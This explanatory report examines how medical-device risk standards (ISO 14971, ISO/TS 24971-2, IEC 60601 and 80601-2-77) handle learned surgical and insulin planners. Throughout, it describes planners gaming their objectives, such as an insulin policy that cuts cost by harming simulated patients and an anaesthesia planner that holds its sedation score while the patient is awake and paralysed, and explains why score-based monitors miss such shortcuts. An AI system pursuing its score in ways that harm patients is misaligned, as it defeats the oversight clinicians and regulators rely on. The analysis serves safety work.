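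In 2022 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, had sewn together two ends of small intestine in four live pigs. The software generated possible stitching plans and the operator selected one, which fits Level 3. STAR's stitches were more consistent than those of surgeons doing the same job. But the planner was not learned, and the tissue had to carry markers for the robot to track. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* describes the plan as rigid and the setting as highly controlled. The Baltimore Sun (2022) reported that the team was looking for a commercial partner to help win approval for human trials. In Robohub's *Interview with Axel Krieger and Justin Opfermann*, the researchers hoped to begin those trials within a few years.

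*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-written planner with two trained policies. The upper policy turns camera images into instructions in ordinary language, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and the lower one turns each instruction into movements. The robot was tested on eight pig gallbladders outside the animal, none of which it had seen before. It clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight without human help.

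Eight successes do not rule out a substantial failure rate. The clipping and cutting phase has 17 tasks. If each task failed 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 16% of operations would fail, but the robot would have a one in four chance of completing eight in a row.

The training data also excluded some difficulties. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. People first dissected the tissue so that both tubes were clearly visible. The team also left out about 10% of specimens because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, though a surgeon can't exclude patients for that reason.

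SRT-H is known for correcting its own mistakes. In one video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the clip applier goes for both tubes at once and the upper policy redirects it to one. The researchers deliberately taught the robot to recover from errors, so this correction is less inventive than it looks. They put the instruments in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, then recorded a person getting out of them. The robot also coped with red dye standing in for blood, which it had not seen in training, but the dye changed how the scene looked without requiring a new plan.

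An earlier robot from the same group gives a better example of a recovery that nobody had demonstrated. If it dropped a needle, it picked the needle up and carried on. Krieger says in Popular Science's *Watch a robot operate on a pork loin* that he had not taught it to do this. The robot had learned to pick up needles as an ordinary task, so it presumably began that task again. This was useful on a pork loin, but in a patient the surgeon might want the robot to stop while somebody checks what the needle has touched.

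By 2026, learned policies were operating on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded a surgeon's hand-held instruments during appendix operations on four rabbits and trained a policy on 849 of the recordings. The policy then controlled two robot arms and their instruments, including one that cuts with electric current, in operations on four other rabbits. It completed three of the four operations, taking between 15 and 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a joint limit stopped the robot before the policy acted, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

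The surgeon pressed a key to tell the policy which phase the operation was in, because the software's own estimate agreed with the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. The policy chose only the movements within a phase, so it could not decide, for example, to cut before lifting the appendix.

Yee and colleagues also found that prediction error, a common measure of quality, was a misleading guide to safety. They tested versions of the policy that differed in how much of a ready-made image model the training could alter. As training could alter more of the model, the error in predicting the surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A manufacturer who chose the version with the lowest error would have chosen the least safe one. Each percentage comes from only 16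 runs, but the difference between the extremes is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also gave software some of the design work. An AI coding agent wrote and revised the policies that steered a motorised endoscope into an opening, and people authorised each policy before it ran. The researchers suggested lining the endoscope up before advancing it. The agent implemented this with a trained policy that steered and a rule that commanded a forward push once the policy had predicted four times in a row that little steering was needed.

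The logic looked sound on recorded data, but on the real endoscope all 16 attempts ended in an emergency stop. The recordings came from two separate tasks and contained nothing like the sudden switch from one to the other. The endoscope typically lunged forward 0.15 seconds into the attempt, before most people could react, and the policy had no way to stop on contact. Agler lists among the risks of autonomy that a device can carry out a mistake before the user can interrupt it. The attempts also failed at their task, so the lunge was an ordinary error rather than an unanticipated solution.

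The agent then developed a policy that could stop, and improved it over four versions. Successes rose from 2 in 21 attempts to 17 in 21, and no emergency stops occurred after the first version. In a later test on tissue from three pigs, the final version succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts, while both an experienced and a novice human operator succeeded every time. During the revisions, the agent used failed attempts to mark situations in which the endoscope should not advance, so it was helping to define good behaviour, which is normally the designers' job.

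### UpDoc and its language model

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the app's maker announced in June 2026 what it called the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. But in September, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. The same article quotes UpDoc's chief executive and describes the company as using agentic AI, without mentioning the contradiction.

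The FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281) on 23 December 2025 as equivalent to an existing insulin dose calculator called d-Nav. According to the agency's documents, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for changing the dose. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. The software applies the clinician's rules and by default changes a dose by no more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the rules do not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

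The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires any later changes under the company's pre-approved plan to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic". The summary contains no reference to AI or language models. The company tested the software, its security and its usability, but did no clinical study.

The record confirms the fixed dosing rules and the conversational data entry, but not the technology behind the conversation. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes a language model that handles the conversation and a locked algorithm that sets the dose. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, likewise describes a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Perhaps the FDA regards the chat as a method of data entry and so does not count UpDoc as a generative AI device.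 That would reconcile the two statements, but the FDA has not publicly given this explanation.

UpDoc is not a planner, because it follows rules the clinician has written and has no objective for which it could find a surprising solution. It could still cause harm through a more familiar kind of error in the conversation. If a patient says "fifty-eight" and the software records 158, it will apply the rules correctly to the wrong number and may raise the dose of somebody whose glucose is already too low.

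### How much room for invention?

Cleared devices have little room to invent a harmful plan and carry it out unchecked. Insulin controllers act without a person's approval, but they choose only how much of one drug to give. Radiotherapy software has a huge range of options, but specialists have time to inspect its plan before treatment. The bone, biopsy and hair robots work on a narrow task and wait for a surgeon's decision. None of the cleared devices described here clearly combines a learned planner, a wide choice of actions and freedom to act without a person's approval, although public records contain too little detail about the software to rule it out.

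Research systems plan much more freely. SRT-H combined all three on organs outside the body, and the rabbit policy moved two instruments freely within each phase. But both learned by imitating people. Training strengthened movements that resembled a demonstration and didn't score treatment results, so there was no such score for a shortcut to raise. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves its score by trial and error, gives more scope for shortcuts. Yee and colleagues cite one such project, which trained policies in simulation and then used them in a live animal to hold back tissue, pick up gauze and place clips.

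The problem may therefore arise first in insulin delivery, even though robotic surgery attracts more attention. The cost-saving policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained seriously harmed simulated patients, although it controlled only the insulin dose, as a commercial pump does. A manufacturer could put a similar learned policy into an existing pump without adding mechanical parts, and the pump would deliver each dose without a clinician seeing it first.

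## Does ISO 14971 cover harm from a device that works as designed?

A manufacturer that put a learned policy into an insulin pump would have to analyse its risks, normally by following ISO 14971. A common complaint about medical hazard analysis is that it only lists the ways components can fail. If ISO 14971 required only that, it would not cover the cost-saving insulin policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained, because the sensor, pump and software would all be working as built.

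### Normal and fault conditions

ISO 14971 covers harm from a device that works as designed, contrary to the complaint. Clause 5.4 of the standard (ISO, 2019) requires manufacturers to identify and document a device's "known and foreseeable hazards" in "both normal and fault conditions". The clause uses "shall", which ISO reserves for mandatory requirements. ISO confirmed the 2019 edition as current in March 2025.

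The companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971, states more explicitly that hazardous situations can arise without a fault, while a device is performing as intended. Its example is an automated defibrillator, which gives the patient an electric shock as part of its normal operation.

The defibrillator's designers chose the shock, though, and could describe it in advance. The guidance is less helpful for solutions that no designer chose or anticipated. It covers fault-free harm under a general heading, but gives separate subclauses to faults, random faults, systematic faults and security vulnerabilities.

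Engineers could also disagree about whether a planner that chooses harmful doses is in a normal or a fault condition. Suppose the anaesthesia pump's planner gives a lot of muscle relaxant and hardly any sedative. One engineer might call the cost formula a systematic fault because it omits something that matters. Another might say the pump is in its normal condition because it is minimising exactly the cost in its specification. Clause 5.4 applies either way, whereas car makers use a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm without malfunction. But an analyst looking for faults will probably check whether the code computes the formula correctly. It does, so that check would not reveal what the formula omits.

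The rules on misuse don't fill this gap. Van Vroonhoven notes that the 2019 edition was the first to define reasonably foreseeable misuse. The definition covers use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A planner's choice of drug rates isn't human behaviour. The definition would apply if a hospital used the pump on children when the manufacturer intended it only for adults, even if nobody had predicted how the planner would then respond.

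### Why an incomplete list can pass inspection

The complaint is fairer as a description of practice than of the standard. *Greenlight Guru's ISO 14971:2019 & TR 24971 Explained* warns that FMEA alone does not meet the standard because it addresses only single faults, so manufacturers need several methods to cover normal conditions as well. The warning suggests that some manufacturers do rely on FMEA alone, but it comes from a company that sells quality management software and does not include a count. Manufacturers seldom publish their risk management files, so outsiders can't measure how many rely on FMEA or how many hazards those files miss.

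The checks in ISO 14971 don't show whether a manufacturer has identified every hazard. The standard requires the manufacturer to trace each identified hazard through analysis, evaluation and control, and to confirm at the end that it has considered the risks from all identified hazardous situations. Inspectors check compliance by examining the risk management file. They can trace any listed hazard to a tested control, but they can't tell from the file whether the manufacturer missed any hazards.

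A manufacturer could estimate the shortfall with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Two teams analyse the same device separately and compare their lists. If the first finds a hazards, the second finds b, and c appear on both lists, then:

estimated total = (a × b) / c

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 60, and the teams have found 50 different hazards between them, so about 10 are probably missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful for a planner. If both teams use FMEA, neither is likely to find a harmful plan that involves no failure, and their close agreement would make the combined list look more complete than it is.

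ISO 14971 does not require manufacturers to use FMEA. A note to clause 5.4 suggests using systematic techniques that "cover the specific situation" to identify hazardous situations nobody has recognised before. These could include methods such as STPA, but the note is not binding, and manufacturers decide which techniques fit.

### When is a planner's solution foreseeable?

The duty to identify hazards extends only to known and foreseeable ones, so much depends on a word that ISO 14971 does not define. An analyst can describe the same danger in more or less detail, and whether it is foreseeable depends on how much detail the description includes. The anaesthesia pump illustrates this:

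| Description | For the anaesthesia pump | Can an analyst write it down before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Too much relaxant, too little sedative | Yes, from the list of drugs the pump can give |
| Hazardous situation | The patient is awake and cannot move | Yes, anaesthetists have long known of this danger |
| Type of sequence | The planner lowers the score by some means other than sedation | Yes, researchers have documented similar shortcuts |
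| Exact sequence | A particular series of drug rates over an hour | No, it is one of about 10²⁵ possible plans |

On a narrow reading, a harmful plan is foreseeable only if somebody could have predicted roughly what the planner would do. Most unanticipated solutions would then fall outside the duty. On a broad reading, a harmful plan is foreseeable if the manufacturer could have known that planners find shortcuts of this type.

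The broad reading fits better with how analysts already treat software. They treat bugs as foreseeable even when they don't know which one a program contains, so they assume there may be one and ask what it could do to the patient. This type of hazard is also well documented. Pan and colleagues published their glucose experiments in 2022, and Laidlaw and colleagues followed in 2024. A company that began developing a learned insulin planner in 2026 would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a harmful shortcut.

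However, a broad reading can produce a useless entry. "The planner meets its objective in a harmful way" is true of any planner, and an engineer can't use it to decide what to build or test. An analyst can instead describe the hazardous situation, which for the pump could be "relaxant is active while sedation is inadequate". An engineer can design a control for that combination without knowing which of the 10²⁵ plans would produce it.

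This works because the pump has only two drugs, so someone can list the dangerous combinations. It works less well for a surgical robot that might drag a drip line out of a patient's arm, or for an effect that depends on the order of many individually harmless movements. In these cases, the analyst may not be able to name the hazardous situation either.

The guidance on misuse suggests another test of foreseeability. According to ISO/TR 24971, observing people during usability testing can help show whether a misuse is reasonably foreseeable. In its example, a manufacturer puts warnings against reuse on a single-use device. Testing shows that users would understand the warnings but that some are likely to reuse the device anyway. The manufacturer must then analyse the risks of reuse and may need a control other than a warning.

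Manufacturers could treat planners the same way, by running them on many simulated patients and adding any harmful plan they find to the analysis. But a company that tests less would then foresee less. The duty means little unless "reasonably" implies a minimum amount of searching, and ISO 14971 does not set one. A regulator or a court would have to decide afterwards whether the company had searched enough.

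### Software with an unknown probability of failure

After listing a hazardous situation, the manufacturer must estimate its risk. For software, manufacturers usually assume the worst case. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, sorts software into three safety classes. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk, Class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and Class C software could contribute to a serious injury or death. When choosing the class, manufacturers must assume that the probability of software failure is 1. They may count only risk controls outside the software as reducing the risk.

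The assumption does not make harm certain, because other events may still have to occur. Suppose a pump might ignore decimal points, as in Masci's example. The analyst sets the probability of that bug to 1. If nurses type a decimal point in 1 infusion in 20 and fail to notice the wrong number 1 time in 10, then P1, the probability of a hazardous situation, is 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. These figures are invented to illustrate the method, in which only events outside the program reduce the estimate.

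Read literally, the rule applies only when something has failed. A failure here means that the software has not behaved as specified, and a planner that finds the lowest-cost plan has done what its specification requires. A manufacturer could easily extend the reasoning, though, by assuming that the planner will sooner or later propose the harmful plan. That assumption isn't absurdly pessimistic, because a rare flaw quickly becomes likely when a program compares many candidates. If a separate circuit blocks relaxant whenever sedation is inadequate, and fails once in 10,000 operations, P1 becomes 1 × 0.0001.

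That calculation depends on someone having thought of the combination that the circuit blocks. Setting a probability to 1 raises the estimated risk of an entry already in the risk file, but it doesn't add missing entries.

Estimates based only on severity have the same weakness. When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk. The risk management plan must already contain criteria for accepting such risks. The companion guidance recommends setting the criteria before the assessment begins, so that the results can't influence them.

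Van Vroonhoven's example risk chart has four levels of severity and five of probability. Without a probability, the analyst can use only the four severity levels. Leaving a patient awake and paralysed would get the same rating whether the planner compares 10 plans at each step or 1,000, although the larger search could make a flawed choice far more likely. A better objective would not improve the rating either if a serious outcome remained possible. Rating by severity alone does discourage a company from accepting a lethal hazard because someone has guessed that it is rare, and it favours controls that limit how much damage any plan can do.

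### Choosing controls and learning from use

If a risk is unacceptable, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider three kinds of control in order. Inherently safe design comes first, then protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process, and finally safety information and training for users. For the anaesthesia pump, a manufacturer could remove the relaxant channel from the planner's control, so a person has to set it. If that isn't practicable, a separate limiter or an alarm could protect the patient. As a last resort, the manufacturer could use the manual to warn anaesthetists to watch for signs of waking.

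This order suits planners well because the weakest option, warnings in the manual, depends most on foresight. A manual can't warn about a plan nobody has imagined. But if the planner can't access the relaxant channel, no plan can misuse it, even one nobody foresaw.

Manufacturers must verify that each control is in place and effective, then check whether it introduces new hazards or changes existing risks. The last check needs particular care with a planner. If engineers cap the relaxant, a planner that searches will switch to the best-scoring plan that remains, which could exploit a different omission. A manufacturer would therefore have to test the planner again after each new limit, whereas adding a second valve to an ordinary pump doesn't make the pump switch to a new strategy.

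When a manufacturer cannot practicably reduce the risk further, it may still sell the device if evidence shows that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the remaining risk. A learned insulin controller with a known flaw could pass that test if it prevented more injuries than it caused. But the manufacturer needs an estimate of the harm to make this comparison, and it has no such estimate for plans that nobody has seen.

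Because the first list of hazards may be incomplete, Clause 10 of ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to keep collecting information after a device goes on sale and to review it for hazards they had not recognised. If they find one, they have to assess its risk and decide whether to act on devices already in use. ISO/TR 24971 allows limited monitoring for devices with a long history and well-understood risks, but recommends more elaborate monitoring for innovative technology, possibly including clinical follow-up studies. An old pump with a new learned policy should count as innovative, even though it has the same mechanical parts and looks the same to the nurse.

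Feedback of this kind can reveal that an unforeseen plan is hazardous, but only after the plan has injured patients and someone has traced the injuries to it. If each dose is only slightly too low, as with the cost-saving insulin policy, a doctor may well blame the disease for the harm.

### The 2026 machine learning specification

ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), published in June 2026, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. ISO sells the full text, but the public can read parts of the final draft, on which national bodies voted between February and May, and of an earlier draft from August 2025. The committee may have changed some wording before publication, so the details below describe the drafts, except where they come from ISO's summary or a reviewer of the published version.

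The specification goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause and adds advice where machine learning makes a difference. According to SIST's final draft, the specification does not create a new risk management process or expand the existing requirements. It adds nothing to the general guidance for several clauses, including those on management responsibilities, the risk management file and risk evaluation. The table shows the clauses that matter most for planners. The entry for clause 10 follows the August 2025 draft.

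| Clause | What the draft adds | Consequence for an unanticipated solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1, risk analysis | Existing analysis techniques can also be used for machine learning | Manufacturers can keep using FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP |
| 5.5, risk estimation | Severity alone, where nobody can estimate the probability | A rare plan and a likely one may get the same rating |
| 7.1, risk control | Examples such as choice of algorithm, data checks, human oversight and alarms | The objective is not among the examples |
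| 8.1, overall residual risk | A warning about unforeseen and silent failures | Close to the problem, if "failure" includes a harmful success |
| 10.1, post-production | Attention to autonomy, continuous learning and drift | Finds changes in behaviour more easily than a flaw present from the start |

The draft refers to the objective only indirectly. It defines a machine learning algorithm as one that determines a model's parameters from data "according to given criteria". For a planner trained by trial and error, those criteria are the objective. A careful manufacturer could treat the objective as part of the choice and design of the algorithm, which the draft lists under inherently safe design. But the word "given" implies that the criteria are already settled, and when a planner finds an unanticipated solution, the criteria are more likely to be wrong than anything else.

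The warning about silent failures comes closest to describing the anaesthesia pump. According to the final draft, "isolated and unforeseen failures can always occur", even in devices whose developers followed best practice, and some may give the user no sign. A pump holding the sedation score at 50 while the patient lies awake would be silent in this way. But the advice is about evaluating overall residual risk, which the manufacturer does after dealing with the individual hazards. It encourages the manufacturer to allow for unexpected failures when weighing risk against benefit, but doesn't provide a method for finding them.

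The committee added that warning between the two drafts and also changed the related advice on staff. In the August 2025 draft, the risk team could require people with machine learning expertise to identify "ways in which the MLMD can fail" (an MLMD is a medical device that uses machine learning). In the final draft, the team should include such people to identify hazardous situations. The wording no longer implies that harm has to begin with a failure. The final draft also adds simulation to the training expected of the team's algorithm testers, though their job is to identify risk controls.

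### Testing, monitoring and retraining

Both drafts recommend setting a device's acceptance criteria during concept development, the first stage, and the final draft explains that test results could otherwise influence them. This protects against changing the criteria to fit the results, but not against choosing the wrong criteria at the start. If the anaesthesia pump's acceptance criterion is a score near 50, the harmful plan passes. The manufacturer would need a criterion that is not part of the objective, such as the amount of relaxant given or what patients remember after surgery.

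The drafts also require test data to be separate from training data, which is a sound precaution against a model that has memorised its examples. It gives less protection when a planner exploits a flaw in the source of the data. Suppose developers train a policy on 800 virtual patients and test it on 200 others, all from a simulator that never lets blood pressure fall below a fixed minimum. The same overdose would look harmless in both groups. Testing on a separately built simulator would be more likely to expose the flaw.

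After sale, the manufacturer should consider whether it needs to monitor the device's performance. If monitoring is necessary for safety, the risk management plan "shall" describe how to do it in the final draft, where the earlier draft had "should". One thing to watch for is drift, which means slow and unintended changes in performance. A shortcut that the planner has used since its first day would not appear as drift, and monitoring the planner's own score would not detect it either, because the shortcut keeps that score high.

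The August 2025 draft describes two ways to correct a model. Retraining recalculates its parameters with new training data, while "concept improvement" revisits the underlying model, algorithm and acceptance criteria and repeats most of the development. If a harmful plan comes from a wrong objective, the model needs concept improvement, because retraining on more patients with the same objective could make the policy better at the same shortcut. Returning to an earlier version, another control in the drafts, would help only if that version lacked the flaw.

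### What the annexes cover

The specification's four annexes cover bias, examples of hazards, questions for identifying hazards, and autonomy. *NSF's Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion (2026)*, a testing and certification organisation's review of the published text, describes the hazard table in Annex B as the specification's most practically valuable part. Each of the table's 15 rows lists a hazard, a foreseeable sequence of events, the resulting harm and possible controls. The hazards cover data quality, overfitting (learning the training data too closely), bias, data storage, overtrust, problems with the algorithm or model, functionality and diagnostic information.

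None of those headings mentions the objective. A manufacturer could put a misdirected planner under problems with the algorithm or under functionality, but most of the headings concern a model producing a wrong answer or a person relying on it too much. If companies use the table as a benchmark, as NSF suggests, an analysis could match all 15 rows and still omit what the planner might do to improve its score.

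Annex C lists questions that help a team find hazards and characteristics related to safety. NSF reports that the annex was explicitly not intended as a checklist. The manufacturer of a planner would do well to add its own questions. What could the device do to raise its score without helping the patient? Which dangerous actions does the objective fail to penalize? Would the team notice if the device took one of them?

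Annex D has a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support at Level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at Level 5. It accompanies the approach of IEC/TR 60601-4-1, which treats the functions of an autonomous device separately. The top level combines two separable properties. A device could act entirely without a person while using a policy that never changes after sale, or learn continuously while only making suggestions. Like the scale for surgical robots, this one is a poor guide to how many different plans a device can make.

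Autonomy still affects the risk. The August 2025 draft warns that a high level of autonomy can reduce users' awareness of the situation and their ability to intervene. This weakens human oversight, which the drafts list as a protective measure, in the devices that may need it most. The experimental endoscope's sudden lunge shows how little time a supervisor may have to intervene.

### What changed from the American guidance

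In 2023, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, published TIR 34971, a technical report that was the closest thing to consensus guidance before 2026. The final draft of the ISO specification acknowledges the report as valuable input. According to NSF, the specification keeps much of the report's content and substantially expands its hazard table. NSF also praises the specification's treatment of autonomy and of changes after sale, which it considers especially hard areas of risk management for machine learning.

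The new document has wider standing because it comes from ISO and applies alongside a standard that manufacturers around the world already use. BSI, the British standards body, has issued it for organisations working in or with the UK. The improvements NSF describes would help a company deal with poor data, overly trusting users or a model that changes over time, but none is specifically about a planner that pursues the wrong objective.

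### Devices outside the specification

The specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. The August 2025 draft had no such exclusion, so the committee added it late. NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models also meet the specification's definition of machine learning. NSF's borderline cases include a language model restricted to choosing from fixed categories and a generative network that removes noise from medical images. Manufacturers of such devices will have to decide for themselves whether the exclusion applies and justify the decision in their risk files.

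The surgical robot SRT-H would also be hard to classify if somebody tried to sell it. Its upper policy produces instructions in ordinary language, and whether that counts as generative AI may depend on how the policy is built. A device that falls outside the specification is still subject to ISO 14971, which applies to medical software whatever technique it uses. Its manufacturer would have to meet the same requirements with less advice.

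The specification also does not cover planners built without machine learning. A program that searches over a hand-written model can exploit an omission in its objective just as a learned policy can. The specification's scope depends on the technique used to build the software, not on whether the device can invent a plan.

### Bounded outputs and ground truth

NSF's broadest criticism is that the specification assumes machine learning models that sort or score their inputs, with a bounded range of outputs, a definable ground truth (the correct answer against which developers check a model), testable acceptance criteria and limited variation in inputs. NSF estimates that most machine learning devices now on the market fit this description. For the others, it says, the guidance will be "useful but incomplete".

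A program that looks for tumours in X-ray images fits ISO 14971 well. It has two possible answers, and a biopsy can show which was right, so the manufacturer can count the errors in a set of images with biopsy results. There are only two kinds of error, a missed tumour and a false alarm, so the manufacturer can also consider in advance what would happen to the patient after each.

A planner can have few enough commands to review individually and still have too many possible plans to review. The anaesthesia pump can issue 121 commands at each step, and an analyst could review them all. But a sequence of commands may cause harm even if none of them is dangerous alone. There are 10²⁵ possible plans, and a team that reviewed a million every second would need more than 300 billion years to finish.

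Ground truth is even harder to establish, because there may be several good ways to treat a patient and the hospital sees only what followed the plan that the device carried out. The sepsis researchers met this difficulty when they tried to judge a policy from the records of patients whom doctors had treated differently. A manufacturer can define success as a measured outcome, but then has to make sure that the measure isn't another stand-in that the planner can satisfy without helping anyone.

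A planner's actions also change what it observes next. An insulin controller that gives too little insulin will soon read high glucose levels that may be rare in the data its developers collected, whereas an image classifier doesn't alter the next patient's X-ray. The planner can therefore cause NSF's condition of limited variation in the inputs to fail in use, even if the condition held during testing.

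Insulin delivery fits the specification's assumptions better than surgery does. The pump controls one drug, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, and doctors broadly agree on which levels are dangerous. A manufacturer could base acceptance criteria on time spent outside a safe glucose range and test the new policy against them by having it treat patients under close supervision. For a robot operating inside the abdomen, the manufacturer would first have to decide which of the many things the robot might touch, stretch or cut to include in the criteria.

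## What do medical robot standards require of a robot that plans?

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria. The standards for electrical medical equipment are more specific, and some set limits that a laboratory can test. For example, equipment may leak only microamperes to milliamperes of current (Chinzei, 2019, *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*). A surgical robot manufacturer might hope to find similar limits for the robot's plans.

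### Basic safety, essential performance and single faults

Most of these standards belong to the IEC 60601 family, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The general standard, IEC 60601-1, applies to nearly all electrical medical equipment. Collateral standards add requirements on a topic that many devices share, such as alarms. Particular standards add to the general requirements, or change them, for one type of device. The family also includes technical reports, which only give advice.

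IEC 60601-1 has two main aims, basic safety and essential performance. Basic safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused directly by physical hazards, such as electric shock, heat or moving parts. Essential performance is any other clinical function whose loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk, such as the anaesthesia pump's delivery of the sedative.

Equipment must stay safe in normal use and under a single fault, meaning that one protective measure is defective or one other abnormal condition is present. Suppose the pump has a limiter and an alarm, and each fails independently in 1 operation in 10,000. One or the other fails in about 1 operation in 5,000, so the pump must stay safe with either one defective. Both fail in only 1 operation in 100 million, and designers can usually neglect that combination if somebody finds and repairs the first fault before the second occurs.

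This reasoning does not help with a plan that gives a lot of relaxant and very little sedative. Nothing has broken, so the probability of harm depends on how often the planner chooses that plan. Suppose the limiter caps relaxant at 10 millilitres an hour and the alarm sounds if the sedation score rises above 60. A plan that uses 9 millilitres an hour and holds the score at 50 triggers neither. Adding a second limiter and alarm with the same settings would not stop it.

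Single-fault design can still protect the patient from some harmful plans. It gives manufacturers a reason to fit limiters and emergency stops that work separately from the main controller, and a limiter meant for a stuck valve will also block any plan that exceeds the same limit. A cautious manufacturer could also treat a harmful plan as the single abnormal condition. The rest of the device would then have to keep the patient safe whatever plan the planner produced, much as IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to assume that software will fail. IEC 60601-1 does not clearly require this, because a planner that optimises its specified objective is arguably behaving normally.

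Essential performance can have the same flaw as the planner's objective. The manufacturer decides how far each essential function may degrade. If the manufacturer specifies a sedation score between 40 and 60, the harmful plan complies. Requiring the patient to be unconscious would rule out that plan, but the manufacturer would then need a way to measure unconsciousness that doesn't rely on the score.

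IEC 60601-1 refers the manufacturer to ISO 14971 for hazards that the IEC 60601 family does not specifically address. The table shows how much the most relevant documents add to this. "Binding" means that a manufacturer must meet the requirements to claim compliance. IEC standards are recommendations unless a law or regulator makes them compulsory.

| Document | Devices | Status | Treatment of a plan that the device chooses |
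|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1 | Nearly all electrical medical equipment | Binding | Left to ISO 14971 |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Devices that control a measurement from the patient | Binding | Covers how the manufacturer develops the controller, but not whether its target is right |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots | Binding | Covers movement more than the choice of movement |
| IEC 80601-2-78 | Rehabilitation robots | Binding | Covers physical interaction more than the choice of therapy |
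| IEC/TR 60601-4-1 | Any of these with some autonomy | Advisory | Addresses it directly, in general terms |

### Closed-loop controllers

IEC 60601-1-10 is the closest thing to a binding standard for the planners that already treat patients without anyone approving each action. It covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, which measure something about the patient, compare it with a target and adjust the treatment to reduce the difference. Automated insulin systems work this way, and so does the hypothetical anaesthesia pump. The scope includes adaptive controllers and neural networks, so the standard still applies if a manufacturer replaces hand-written equations with a trained policy.

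The requirements mainly concern development. The manufacturer has to specify how the controller should respond, allow for differences between patients and for disturbances such as a meal, and then test the result. It also has to define a fallback mode, such as a fixed drug rate, for when a fault stops the controller from working properly.

This process should catch the cost-saving insulin policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained. The policy lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range, and glucose is what the device measures. The anaesthesia pump would be harder to catch because its score stays at the target throughout. A tester would see excellent control, and no fault would trigger the fallback mode. The protection IEC 60601-1-10 gives therefore depends on how closely the measurement follows the patient's actual condition.

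### Movement and stopping in surgical robots

IEC 80601-2-77, which IEC (2019) developed jointly with ISO, was the first international safety standard specifically for surgical robots. The draft that IEC (2017) circulated for comment used the term "medical robots for surgery" in its title, but regulators objected that "robots" implied that the machine, not the surgeon, was performing the operation. The working group settled on "robotically assisted surgical equipment" and agreed that the surgeon keeps some level of control or supervision.

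Robots that plan are still within the scope. The definition covers programmable, powered mechanisms that help place or manipulate an invasive instrument. Chinzei, who led the project, points out that it does not depend on the control algorithm. His examples include the da Vinci, the ARTAS hair robot and the bone-milling robot ROBODOC, later renamed TSolution One. SRT-H would presumably also qualify if a company sold it for operations on patients. Radiotherapy robots such as the CyberKnife do not qualify, because they deliver only energy and make no incision.

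Chinzei gives two kinds of essential performance for a typical surgical robot, which are providing the information the surgeon needs and controlling the instrument's motion. Neither may degrade so far that the risk becomes unacceptable. PMDA, the Japanese medical regulator, likewise mentions instrument position and speed among the matters the standard adds to IEC 60601-1. A robot can do well on all of these while carrying out a bad plan. If the planner specifies a cut 2 millimetres from an artery and the arm cuts exactly there, the motion control has worked correctly, even if no surgeon would have cut so close.

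According to Chinzei, mechanical hazards can arise when a robot departs from its expected trajectory. The surgeon's hand movements determine that trajectory on a remote-controlled robot, while the TSolution One follows a plan the surgeon has approved. If a robot replans during the operation, its manufacturer would need to decide which changes require new approval before defining a departure.

Manufacturers could also overestimate what compliance shows. The IEC presumes that a robot meeting the minimum requirements has acceptable residual risks "unless there is objective evidence to the contrary". That is reasonable for a hazard such as leakage current, which a laboratory has measured. Extending the presumption to a robot's plans would be unwise, because testing how accurately an arm moves doesn't show whether the robot should have made that movement.

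When a robot does something unwanted, a person may be able to stop it. The standard has one annex with equations for stopping performance and minimum distances, and another on stopping functions. Chinzei explains that operators of keyhole surgery robots must watch the movement continuously and that the robot must stop quickly on request. The standard allows an assistant or nurse to watch the parts outside the body, since the surgeon is looking at the endoscope image.

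A simplified calculation shows how far an instrument could travel before it stops, assuming that it keeps its full speed until the end:

distance = speed × (time to react + time to stop)

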